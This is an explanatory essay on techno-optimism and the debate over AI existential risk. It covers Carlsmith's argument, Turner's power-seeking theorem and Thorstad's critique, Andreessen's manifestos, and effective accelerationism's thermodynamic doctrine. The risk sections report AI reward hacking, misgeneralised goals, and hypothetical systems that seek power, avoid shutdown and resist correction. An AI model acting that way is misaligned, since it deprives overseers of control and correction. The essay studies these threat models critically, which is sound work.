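# Techno-optimism and the argument over AI risk

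## What techno-optimism is, and the argument for AI risk that it answers

Techno-optimism is the view that technology has done, and will do, far more good than harm. Techno-optimists usually also think society should advance technology faster. The view is older than computing, but since about 2023 people have used the term mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence, to describe investors, engineers and writers who want to build advanced AI quickly and under light regulation. Their opponents think advanced AI carries a serious existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. These opponents (the concerned, for short) disagree about most other things, and include both people who want to halt AI development and people who run AI companies.

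### What techno-optimists claim

The philosopher John Danaher offers a more exact definition in *Techno-Optimism* (2022). He defines techno-optimism as a stance, meaning a set of beliefs that a person also commits to over time, which holds that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. For the good to prevail, the world must do more than improve. Danaher points out that giving everyone in a miserable world an extra ice cream each week would improve it, but would be no reason for optimism about it. Königs, in a reply to Danaher, distinguishes this view, on which technology makes the world both better and good, from the looser view that technology makes the world better. The looser view is enough for the argument over AI, since the sides disagree about whether AI would leave the world better or worse than it is now.

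Danaher grades techno-optimism by strength. In the strongest version, the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin through technology alone; in the weakest, it only might prevail, by a small margin and with technology's help. Defending any version requires four premises: what the facts are or will be, which values count, that the facts are good by those values, and that technology is a main reason why. Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which Danaher treats as the model case, fills them in with more than two centuries of gains in life expectancy, child survival, income and democratic government.

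That is optimism about the present. Optimists about the future have to forecast inventions, and Danaher concedes to the critics that nobody can do this reliably more than a few years ahead. So he gives up the strong forms of optimism and keeps a modest one. He argues that things may go well if people choose good goals and build the institutions to pursue them, and that believing this makes them more likely to try. He supports that last claim with studies of patients and romantic partners, who tended to do better when they held hopeful beliefs, but these studies are weak evidence about whole societies.

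None of this shows that AI development should go faster. Prospect, a British magazine, describes accelerationists as people who believe that AI will save lives and infer a duty to future generations to speed it up. That duty follows only if the benefits of getting AI sooner outweigh any added risk of disaster from hurrying. Danaher's remarks on institutions are, if anything, a reason not to hurry, since markets select ideas that make a profit, democracies select ideas that please a majority, and neither selects for the good as such. A person can accept the whole factual claim about technology and still want to slow AI down. Many people concerned about AI risk hold this position and are enthusiastic about nearly every other technology.

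### The argument for existential risk

A good record is little comfort, the concerned reply, if the next technology can fail only once. Two versions of their argument matter most. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set it out in six premises for philosophers to pick apart, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put it to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Joined together and stated at its strongest, the argument runs:

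1. AI systems may come to exceed the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and companies and governments have strong reasons to build them.
2. Training may not give those systems the goals that their makers intended.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so systems with the wrong goals will have a reason to seek it and to resist correction.
4. A failure at that level may be irreversible, because the systems would work against any attempt to put it right.
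5. For humanity to lose control permanently in this way would be an existential catastrophe.

The first premise requires more than raw ability. Carlsmith has in mind systems that also make plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining power would achieve. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone.

The premise about goals concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) explains why they expect trouble with alignment. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. They set up billions of numbers, and a method called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the system's error. The final numbers determine how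 the system behaves, but nobody can tell how it will behave by reading them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured humans who left descendants but produced humans who crave ice cream.

Small-scale failures are easy to find, and Thorstad (2026) collects several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers rewarded one system for the height of a red Lego brick's top, hoping that it would stack the red brick on a blue one, but it stood the red brick on end. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when it was somewhere with plenty of keys. The reward was sound in this case, but the system had learned a goal that matched it only in the training environment.

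The third premise relies on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals lead to the same useful means. This also sets AI apart from other dangerous technology. Carlsmith compares it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable AI system with the wrong objective would be.

To explain why mistakes could be irreversible, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a space probe, whose defects often show up only after launch, when no engineer can reach it. They argue that tests on weak systems cannot substitute for testing the first system strong enough to win. Kraus objects that they never explain why the divide between weak and strong systems should be so sharp. If abilities rise gradually, people will get warnings, and each generation of AI could help make the next one safe.

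Each of Carlsmith's premises presupposes the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Five premises at 60 per cent each give a risk of about 8 per cent, so mild doubt about every premise does not defeat the argument. To reduce the risk to zero, a critic has to show that at least one premise is false. Carlsmith put the risk by 2070 at roughly 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Both estimates predate ChatGPT, and he called the first "highly-unstable".

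### Whether almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

Thorstad disputes the third premise. He grants that money would serve many of his own goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, the fact that power would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will seek it, let alone seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Showing that the agent is misaligned isn't enough either, since a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless.

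Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to put the premise on a mathematical footing. In their model an agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state *s* is then

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

where V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, and E averages over the rewards the agent might turn out to have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only the future, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose that the paths open from one state include a relabelled copy of all the paths open from another. Turner and colleagues proved that, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many give the first state more power as give the second more. A companion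 theorem makes the same kind of claim about which moves are best. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so on most shuffles the best policy avoids it.

Thorstad doubts that we can infer much from this about any actual agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, however many rearrangements of its values would have sent it elsewhere. He also proposes a variant that he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorem, most rearrangements of the agent's values now favour entering that network. So either the danger is very easy to fix, or counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do.

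This criticism of the theorem seems right, because training does not choose values at random. It is less effective against the informal worry that training might produce a system with few scruples about what it does for a large gain. Thorstad answers that worry by pointing to the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for sensible reasons. But a chat response is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the means to act.

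### Which premise each side denies

Techno-optimists mostly accept that AI will become very powerful, which is why they are excited about it. They dispute later steps in the argument for AI risk, though not all the same ones.

| Position | Premise in dispute | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| The case from progress and markets (Marc Andreessen) | That AI systems will seek power | AI is a tool, with no wants of its own |
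| Technical optimism about alignment | That training may miss the intended goals | Developers can inspect, test and correct a system as evolution never could |
| Effective accelerationism (e/acc) | For some adherents, that losing control would be a catastrophe | A theory drawn from thermodynamics, on which the growth of intelligence is good in whatever form |
| Successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good | That losing control would be a catastrophe | Our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are |
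| d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's programme | None outright | Speeding up defensive and decentralising technologies could keep a failure from becoming irreversible |

Another group of critics, who are not techno-optimists in the sense used here, disputes the picture in the first premise. Some of them think AI is overrated, while others think it is important but ordinary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still cause great upheaval. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, which they say both utopians and dystopians do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

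Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, has since told a machine learning conference that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of that transformation to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Many AI chief executives instead predict a century of progress in a few years. Kapoor and his colleagues also argue, against people concerned about AI risk, that alignment is only one defence among several and that society's resilience is the neglected one. Their position is reasonable, but Narayanan's exception is a large one, because recursive self-improvement is among the things those people most fear.

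*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) draws another distinction, between "denialists", who dismiss the danger and expect the benefits to far outweigh it, and sceptics, who accept that there is a danger but doubt its extent. The distinction is useful, but the survey then sorts the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that they are wrong.

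### From Julian Simon to Marc Andreessen

Modern techno-optimism owes much to the economist Julian Simon, who answered environmentalists' warning that growth would exhaust the planet in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). In Danaher's retelling, Simon argued that growth depends on ideas, that ideas are in principle unlimited, and that people can invent substitutes when a material runs short. Simon was writing about resources, and a shortage gives people time to adapt. Much of the present dispute is about whether the same confidence is justified for a technology that might fail suddenly.

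The Extropians, a movement that the philosopher Max More helped start in California in the late 1980s, combined a similar faith in markets and invention with the hope of remaking human beings to live much longer and be more intelligent. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. On their email list in the 1990s, they also discussed the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and everything changes. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote an influential essay about it in 1993. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), consider it a scandal that this dream still shapes debate. They note that it always had two possible endings: machines casually eliminate humanity, or humans become like gods.

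Yudkowsky, now the best-known pessimist about AI, was on that list when he was young, and he began as an accelerationist. He wanted superintelligence as soon as possible because he assumed that such an intelligent mind would work out what was right, and in 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute to help build it. Within a few years he had changed his mind because he came to accept the second premise, that intelligence guarantees nothing about goals. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began working on the danger instead.

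Effective accelerationism appeared online in 2022. Its name parodies effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that includes many of the people worried about AI risk. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who first became known for developing early web browsers, published "Why AI Will Save the World". His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October and did the most to link the older term "techno-optimism" to the debate over AI risk.

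### The camps in September 2026

By September 2026 the dispute was prominent enough that the news agency AFP published a guide to its main figures, which eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). Its "doomers" include Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Max Tegmark, who organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause; and Yudkowsky. Its accelerationists include Andreessen; the former White House AI adviser David Sacks; Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator; Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and thinks their warnings are overblown. It places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a cautious middle group.

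AFP sorts people by their attitude to speed and danger, which leaves out their reasons. Amodei builds the kind of system that Yudkowsky wants nobody to build. LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about the facts, while Huang's company sells the chips. Party politics is no better guide. Michel Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that one AI bill put Elizabeth Warren in agreement with Steve Bannon. AFP's categories also leave out Buterin, who takes the danger seriously but wants to build anyway, and the researchers who complained that Tegmark's letter drew attention away from harms the AI industry was already causing.

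## The case from progress and markets

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, wrote two essays in 2023 arguing for building AI quickly. He wrote the first, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in reaction to what he called a "hysterical freakout" in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). In it he considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs, deepen inequality and help bad people do bad things. He rejects all but the last. The second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, is a creed about technology and markets in general, and many of its sentences begin "We believe".

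Wright (2024) complains in *Marc Andreessen's Mindless Techno-optimism* that both essays make sweeping assertions with hardly any elaboration. The complaint is fair, and Andreessen often leaves out a premise he needs. But the essays contain several distinct arguments, some much better than others.

### Growth and markets

Andreessen's economic argument starts from the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth". He writes that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he argues, only technology can be a lasting source of growth. He thinks free markets are the best way to produce it because prices bring together knowledge that no central planner could collect, a point he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He adds that markets spread the gains, citing William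 Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its value. Wright reads him as arguing that regulators should not intervene.

Much of this is standard economics, but it does not show that free exchange is safe. A buyer and a seller make a deal because both expect to gain, and neither has to count the harm to anyone else. Nordhaus's figure leaves out such harm. A company whose AI caused a catastrophe would bear only a small share of the harm, much as it captures only a small share of the benefit. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies and calls himself a techno-optimist, replied to the manifesto in *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*. He observes that Andreessen never mentions the airworthiness rules that keep planes extremely safe, and those rules have not stopped people flying.

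Andreessen also thinks that what people buy is a better guide to their opinion of technology than what they tell pollsters. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he says technology's critics are "all tapping away on their iPhones". But buying a phone doesn't show that someone accepts a risk that some other product imposes on everybody.

Andreessen infers from comparative advantage that employment will stay high whatever machines can do. Comparative advantage is David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything does well to buy most things from other people. The principle does mean that people and machines could both gain from trade, but it doesn't prevent wages from falling very low. If a machine can do a clerk's work for a dollar a day, nobody will pay the clerk much more than that. Andreessen answers that prices would then fall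 to almost nothing. That might happen to the prices of things machines make, but land would still be scarce.

### More intelligence, better outcomes

His case for AI in particular starts from the claim that intelligent people do better in almost every domain, from health and income to resolving conflicts. He also credits intelligence with building civilisation and, by his estimate, raising living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Because AI will "profoundly augment human intelligence", he argues, it will improve nearly everything, and building it is a moral obligation. He imagines a tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, and advisers who help generals to avoid needless bloodshed.

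Andreessen's first premise compares individuals, and some of what intelligent people gain comes from outcompeting others. If everyone became cleverer overnight, the number of high-status jobs would stay about the same. The historical premise is stronger. In his notes on the essay, Alan Jacobs accepts it and adds that most of the rise in living standards came in the past hundred years. But he objects that Andreessen lists the successes of intelligence and leaves out its failures, including the weapons that science made possible. He also doubts the point about generals, because nations at war are often trying to kill people and would use good advice to kill more.

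A techno-optimist can accept all this and reply that the successes have far outweighed the failures. A harder problem is that intelligence benefits whoever has it. Human intelligence has been good for humans on the whole, but disastrous for many species that got in their way. So the argument works for AI that extends human abilities or does what people want. If an AI system had goals that conflicted with ours, making it more intelligent would make things worse. Andreessen therefore needs a reason to think that AI could never have such goals.

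### Whether a machine can want anything

He argues that the fear of AI rests on "a profound category error" because it attributes to machines wants that only living things can have. Living things have wants because billions of years of evolution prepared them to fight for survival. AI, which he compares to a toaster, is mathematics and computer code that people own and control. Because it isn't alive, he says, it doesn't want anything, including to kill people.

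However, a machine can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program has no desires in the ordinary sense, but it will find a way to take your queen. The planning systems that Carlsmith worries about don't have to be biological either. Such systems were still weak in 2023, but companies now sell AI agents that take an objective from a user and work on it for hours, writing code, running it, reading the error messages and trying something else when the first attempt fails. Whether such an agent might treat a person's attempt to stop it as another obstacle depends on how its makers trained it, not on whether it is alive or whether we call its behavior wanting.

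Some people who favor AI share this complaint. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, an investor at a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups accepts every benefit Andreessen lists but rejects this argument.

Jacobs also spotted an inconsistency. Early in the essay, Andreessen promises AI tutors that are "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", but a few pages later he says AI is only code. A defender could say that "compassionate" describes how the tutor will behave, whatever goes on inside it. That is reasonable, but then people who worry about AI can also use "goal" to describe behavior.

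A better argument is that evolution shaped humans to compete for survival and status, while engineers train AI systems for other purposes, so AI systems may never acquire the drives that make humans dangerous. This could be right, but it is a claim about what training produces, and only evidence about training can support it.

Andreessen's assurance that people will control AI has a separate weakness. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, published *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* a week after the essay. He called it "obviously false" that people completely control any system they build, and thought that a programmer like Andreessen should know better. He pointed out that the scientists who built Chernobyl didn't want it to melt down. AI systems will also have operators, who could make terrible mistakes as Chernobyl's did. And Andreessen expects a great deal to depend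 on AI. In the full text that a16z published, he predicts that AI is "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world".

### Past panics

Andreessen also argues from history that the alarm over AI is probably false. He says every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic in which people expected it to destroy the world, society, or both, and society survived each time. He cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old fears about new inventions, for examples. He concedes that many technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic can begin from a legitimate concern.

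Past false alarms about technology are some reason to doubt new ones. Anyone who believed every alarm since the mechanical loom would often have been wrong, and people in each generation thought their own case was different. But a collection of failed predictions can't show how often such predictions fail, because it omits the ones that came true. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. Some warnings also look foolish now because people acted on them. Flying, for example, is safe partly because regulators took crashes seriously.

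Andreessen also sometimes misreads the record. He counts the fear of outsourcing in the 2000s as a panic that proved wrong, because by 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. Wright replies that people feared jobs would move from rich countries to poor ones. Global totals cannot show whether that hurt American workers, and Wright thinks outsourcing and automation both hurt many of them.

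Extinction poses a further difficulty, because nobody survives to record a warning that came true. Suppose that each of ten technologies has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out whoever develops it, and that a thousand planets try to develop all ten. About 350 will survive, since 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is roughly 0.35. Historians on those planets will find ten frightening technologies and ten false alarms about extinction, just as they would if all ten had been harmless. Philosophers disagree about whether the survivors could still treat their survival as some evidence of safety. Survivors could also look for near misses, and the history of nuclear weapons has several. Marcus notes that the manifesto mentions nuclear power but never nuclear war.

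The record of past technologies is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of mass unemployment or social collapse, but it is little help in judging whether a new technology could kill everyone.

Andreessen also objects that the warning is unscientific. He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and what would falsify it. Nobody can safely run an experiment on extinction, but researchers can test some of the claims that support the warning, such as whether training gives systems goals that their makers never intended. The same demand applies to Andreessen's own confident prediction that AI will not kill us, for which he names no test.

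### Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen argues against regulation using two terms that economists take from Prohibition, "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they believed drink was ruining the country, while bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competitors. In the AI debate, the Baptists are people who believe in the danger ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and the Bootleggers are chief executives who would welcome rules that keep out start-ups and open-source rivals. He says the Bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers supported as a cure for banks "too big to fail", but which left the same banks larger than before. Fortune (2023) accepted that the same giants still dominate Wall Street, but noted that that year's regional banking crisis had exposed weaknesses elsewhere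 in the system.

The "Baptists and bootleggers" argument deserves an answer as a warning about legislation. Anyone who proposes a licensing scheme for AI should be able to explain why it won't simply protect the largest companies. But the argument is worthless as evidence about AI itself, just as bootleggers' profits from Prohibition were no evidence about whether alcohol damages the liver. Andreessen comes close to admitting this when he writes that reformers serve as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

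Andreessen also suspects that some of the Baptists take salaries or grants to spread alarm. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen offers as proof and found a project by Stanford researchers, who reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. Andreessen applies John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer to people who build AI while warning about it: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He attributes the rest of the alarm to a cult.

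The same test counts against Andreessen, since a16z makes money when AI companies grow. Traders say that investors who praise what they own are "talking their book". This suspicion came up in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, although the interviewer, Ben Thompson, generally agrees with him. Disqualifying arguments because of financial interest would exclude most of the best-known speakers on both sides.

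By the autumn of 2026 people were making a similar argument from the left. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that accepting a choice between apocalypse and redemption means ignoring data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the possibility of destruction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Andreessen thinks executives encourage fear to get regulation, whereas Lennard thinks their fear draws attention away from harms that already exist. Both may be right about some executives, but neither explanation bears on whether the fear is justified.

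Marcus also thinks that talk of the end of the world has made matters worse, but he responds to it better. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) disputes the prediction that humanity might be gone within about five years, and defends Jacob Coxon, the former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who made it, against attacks on his character.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *The Dial of Progress*, tries to explain why a man as intelligent as Andreessen would publish arguments that seem "bizarrely poor". He guesses that Andreessen sees politics as a single dial that runs from less progress to more. On this view, any talk of danger, however well founded, turns the dial down for housing and energy as well as for AI, and leads to rules that favour established firms without preventing the danger. Mowshowitz would turn the dial up almost as far as it goes, but he wants an exception for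 extinction because "Progress is no use if you are dead". His explanation, like much else in the dispute, is speculation about another man's motives. But it identifies a view that a sensible person could hold, that the danger is real and public alarm will only make policy worse.

### Lives lost to delay

In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He assumes that AI will prevent many deaths from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and that whoever slows it is to blame for the people who die in the meantime.

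His assumption about medicine and safety is plausible, but the charge of murder is not, since by that standard anyone who requires a clinical trial is a murderer. Trials keep some drugs from patients whom those drugs would have saved. We accept those deaths because untested drugs also kill and maim people. The usual example is thalidomide, which Marcus lists among the manifesto's omissions. An American regulator's demand for more data kept it off the market there while it damaged thousands of babies in other countries. Delay does harm, as Andreessen says, but he leaves out the harm that haste may do.

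### The dangers Andreessen accepts

Andreessen agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He doesn't think a ban could stop them, since anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open-source software, and enforcing a ban would take a world government that watched every computer. He proposes enforcing existing laws, which already prohibit hacking the Pentagon and making bioweapons, and using AI for cyberdefence and biological defence.

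The proposal for defence is sensible, and Buterin later built a programme around a similar idea. The reliance on criminal law is less convincing for the worst cases, because prosecuting a terrorist after a pandemic doesn't undo the deaths, and the threat of prison does little to deter a terrorist who is suicidal.

Andreessen thinks the greatest danger is that China will win the race to build AI and spread its system of surveillance abroad, so he wants the West to build as fast as it can. Patel answers that much of the harm from a Chinese victory would come from Chinese developers ignoring alignment, in which case an American victory helps only if American developers pay attention to it. Patel may be underrating Chinese caution, since a government that wants AI to enforce its politics has strong reason to want it obedient. Either way, the race gives no country a reason to neglect alignment.

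### Whether the solution arrives in time

The manifesto also expresses a more general confidence that more technology can solve any material problem. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist whom Andreessen names as a patron saint of techno-optimism, makes a careful argument for a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that any physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or possible for people who have the right knowledge. If a change were impossible no matter how much anyone knew, that impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and therefore a law. So if no law of nature prevents people from removing some evil, it persists only because they don't yet know enough.

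Even if this is correct, it shows only that a solution exists, not when anyone will find it. Deutsch uses his optimism to explain failure, not to prophesy success. Andreessen writes that starvation led to the Green Revolution and pandemics to vaccines, but his examples leave out the delay. Smallpox killed people for many centuries before anyone had a vaccine against it. Humanity as a whole survived while it was learning. If people concerned about AI risk are right that the first serious failure of a very powerful AI could be final, people would need to know how to align it before they built it.

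Deutsch argues that a society that halts progress remains exposed to dangers it hasn't foreseen, and that only progress can give it the knowledge to meet them. That is a good reason not to halt science, but a much weaker reason to build any particular technology first. A society could put its effort into alignment, medicine and asteroid defence before it put more into raw AI capability. Hurrying could still help if more capable AI sped up the work on alignment, as it might, but how much it would help is a practical question that Deutsch's argument doesn't settle.

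Andreessen closes the manifesto by quoting Deutsch, who says optimism is a duty because the future is open, and so "we are all responsible for what it holds". Marcus draws almost the same lesson but uses it to criticize Andreessen, arguing that optimism means working on the risks rather than declaring a good outcome inevitable.

### Andreessen in 2025 and 2026

Andreessen now advises the President of the United States as a member of his council on science and technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026). "P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

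Andreessen's arguments have changed less than the technology has. Early in 2025, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, he described his best case for the next two years as "the roaring 20s". That August, according to his firm a16z's account of Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, he still held that AI is "best understood as code" and compared worries about it to the old debates over nuclear power. In January 2026 a16z re-released its 2023 interview with him about the first essay. That June, according to a16z's summary of Malice and Andreessen (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, he told the writer Michael Malice that common fears of technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity, and that AI will expand human abilities rather than replace them.

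In 2023 Andreessen mocked people who say "this time is different" about machines and jobs. The phrase now appears, as "Why 'This Time Is Different'", in the title of StationLM's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser*, a summary of an interview from 2026. He can consistently think that AI is more powerful than earlier technologies and will still be good for workers. But the history of earlier technologies such as the loom is weaker evidence about AI the more AI differs from them.

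Andreessen has also shifted his emphasis towards the obstacles to progress. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he says that many of the biggest barriers are institutional rather than technological, and blames regulation, policy and a shortage of infrastructure. In April, discussing agents and self-improving systems in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, he called both utopians and "doomers" "too optimistic" about the pace of change. If he is right about the pace, the case for alarm is weaker, because people will have more time to notice and correct mistakes. But slow institutions provide some of that time, and he wants to speed them up.

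## Effective accelerationism, and the view that AI may replace humanity

Andreessen's argument depends on AI remaining a tool that serves people. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is based on a theory about matter and energy, and its founders do not assume that the future will belong to humans.

According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user who called himself Beff Jezos launched effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022 with an announcement that he admits was a bit of a "shitpost". That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both writing under pseudonyms, set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* describes him as a former quantum computing researcher at Google X who founded a hardware start-up, Extropic,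 and began e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to pessimism about growth and technology.

### The doctrine

The theory starts from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's atoms would look the same from outside. Hot coffee cools because its heat has vastly more ways to spread through the room than to stay in the cup. Order can still increase in one place if disorder increases more elsewhere. A refrigerator, for example, cools food but warms the kitchen. Living things also maintain their order by increasing the disorder of their surroundings. They take in free energy (energy that can do work), such as sunlight or food, and give off heat.

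Verdon and bayeslord build on this in five steps:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Life, evolution and intelligence are all cases of this tendency, because each helps matter to find and use energy.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms of the same kind. Capitalism moves resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, and is therefore "a form of intelligence".
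4. Central control damages the process, because regulators rely on crude models and suppress the variety that adaptation needs.
5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up, towards bigger and smarter civilisations that use more energy.

In a footnote they credit the third step to Nick Land, a British philosopher whose 1990s writings founded an earlier accelerationism. Land did not expect people to benefit. Ecstatic Integration says he aimed to liberate what technology wants, and sees in this a hatred of the human condition. *The no-human future* (2026), by a scholar of Land's work, also distinguishes his dark vision from that of the "tech bros" who treat accelerationism as a weapon. E/acc took from Land the idea that markets think, but mostly dropped his pessimism. Some older accelerationists disown e/acc for its cheerfulness. When Garry Tan of Y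 Combinator wrote that e/acc was about creating "as much human abundance as possible", Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) welcomed the remark as confirmation that e/acc was only "a centrist accelerationism".

### What England's physics shows

England first calculated the least heat that an organism must give off to reproduce (*Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, 2012). The minimum is higher for faster growth and more durable copies. He estimated that an *E. coli* bacterium, which can divide in 20 minutes, gives off less than three times its minimum, and he was impressed that it wasted so little.

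The fact that a process must produce a minimum amount of entropy doesn't explain why it happens, just as the price of bread doesn't explain why people buy it. *Dissipative delusions* (2024) accuses Ilya Prigogine, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on patterns far from equilibrium, of a similar confusion. Creating order does produce entropy, but this doesn't show that disequilibrium is the source of order.

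E/acc relies more on a later paper, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014). It starts from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

*P*(reverse) / *P*(forward) = exp(−Δ*S*)

Here Δ*S* is the entropy that a process adds to its surroundings. A glass that falls and shatters warms the floor slightly, and because the relation is exponential, the shards are extremely unlikely to draw the heat back and reassemble. Verdon and bayeslord infer from this relation that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. But the relation only compares the probability of a process with that of its reversal. It doesn't predict whether the glass will fall, or what else might happen to it. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) raises this objection and calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial".

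To compare two different outcomes, A and B, England and his colleagues needed more terms:

ln(*P*<sub>A</sub> / *P*<sub>B</sub>) = Δln Ω + Δln *R* + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω counts the microscopic arrangements that belong to an outcome, *R* is the chance of returning from it to the start, Ψ is the average entropy given off on the way to the outcome, and Φ corrects for how much that entropy varies. All else being equal, the outcome with more dissipation is more likely. But this condition rarely holds, and Perunov and colleagues describe the equation as a "tug-of-war". They state that a system that maximises Ψ alone is not necessarily a likely outcome, because Φ may rise with it.

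In their simplest example, a particle sits between two identical states. An outside force shakes the left state and the barrier in front of it, so the particle jumps left more often, giving off heat when it does. They had to design the shaking carefully to keep the chance of return the same on both sides. Nobody can calculate that chance for a rainforest or an economy, and it could easily outweigh the dissipation.

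In 2015, the physicist Jeremy England warned that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A reader of *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that tests e/acc's physics, quotes this warning.

### The physicists' replies

Physicists generally accepted England's mathematics but disagreed about what it meant. The Harvard biophysicist Eugene Shakhnovich told Quanta Magazine that the ideas were promising but "extremely speculative", especially as applied to life (*A New Physics Theory of Life*, 2014).

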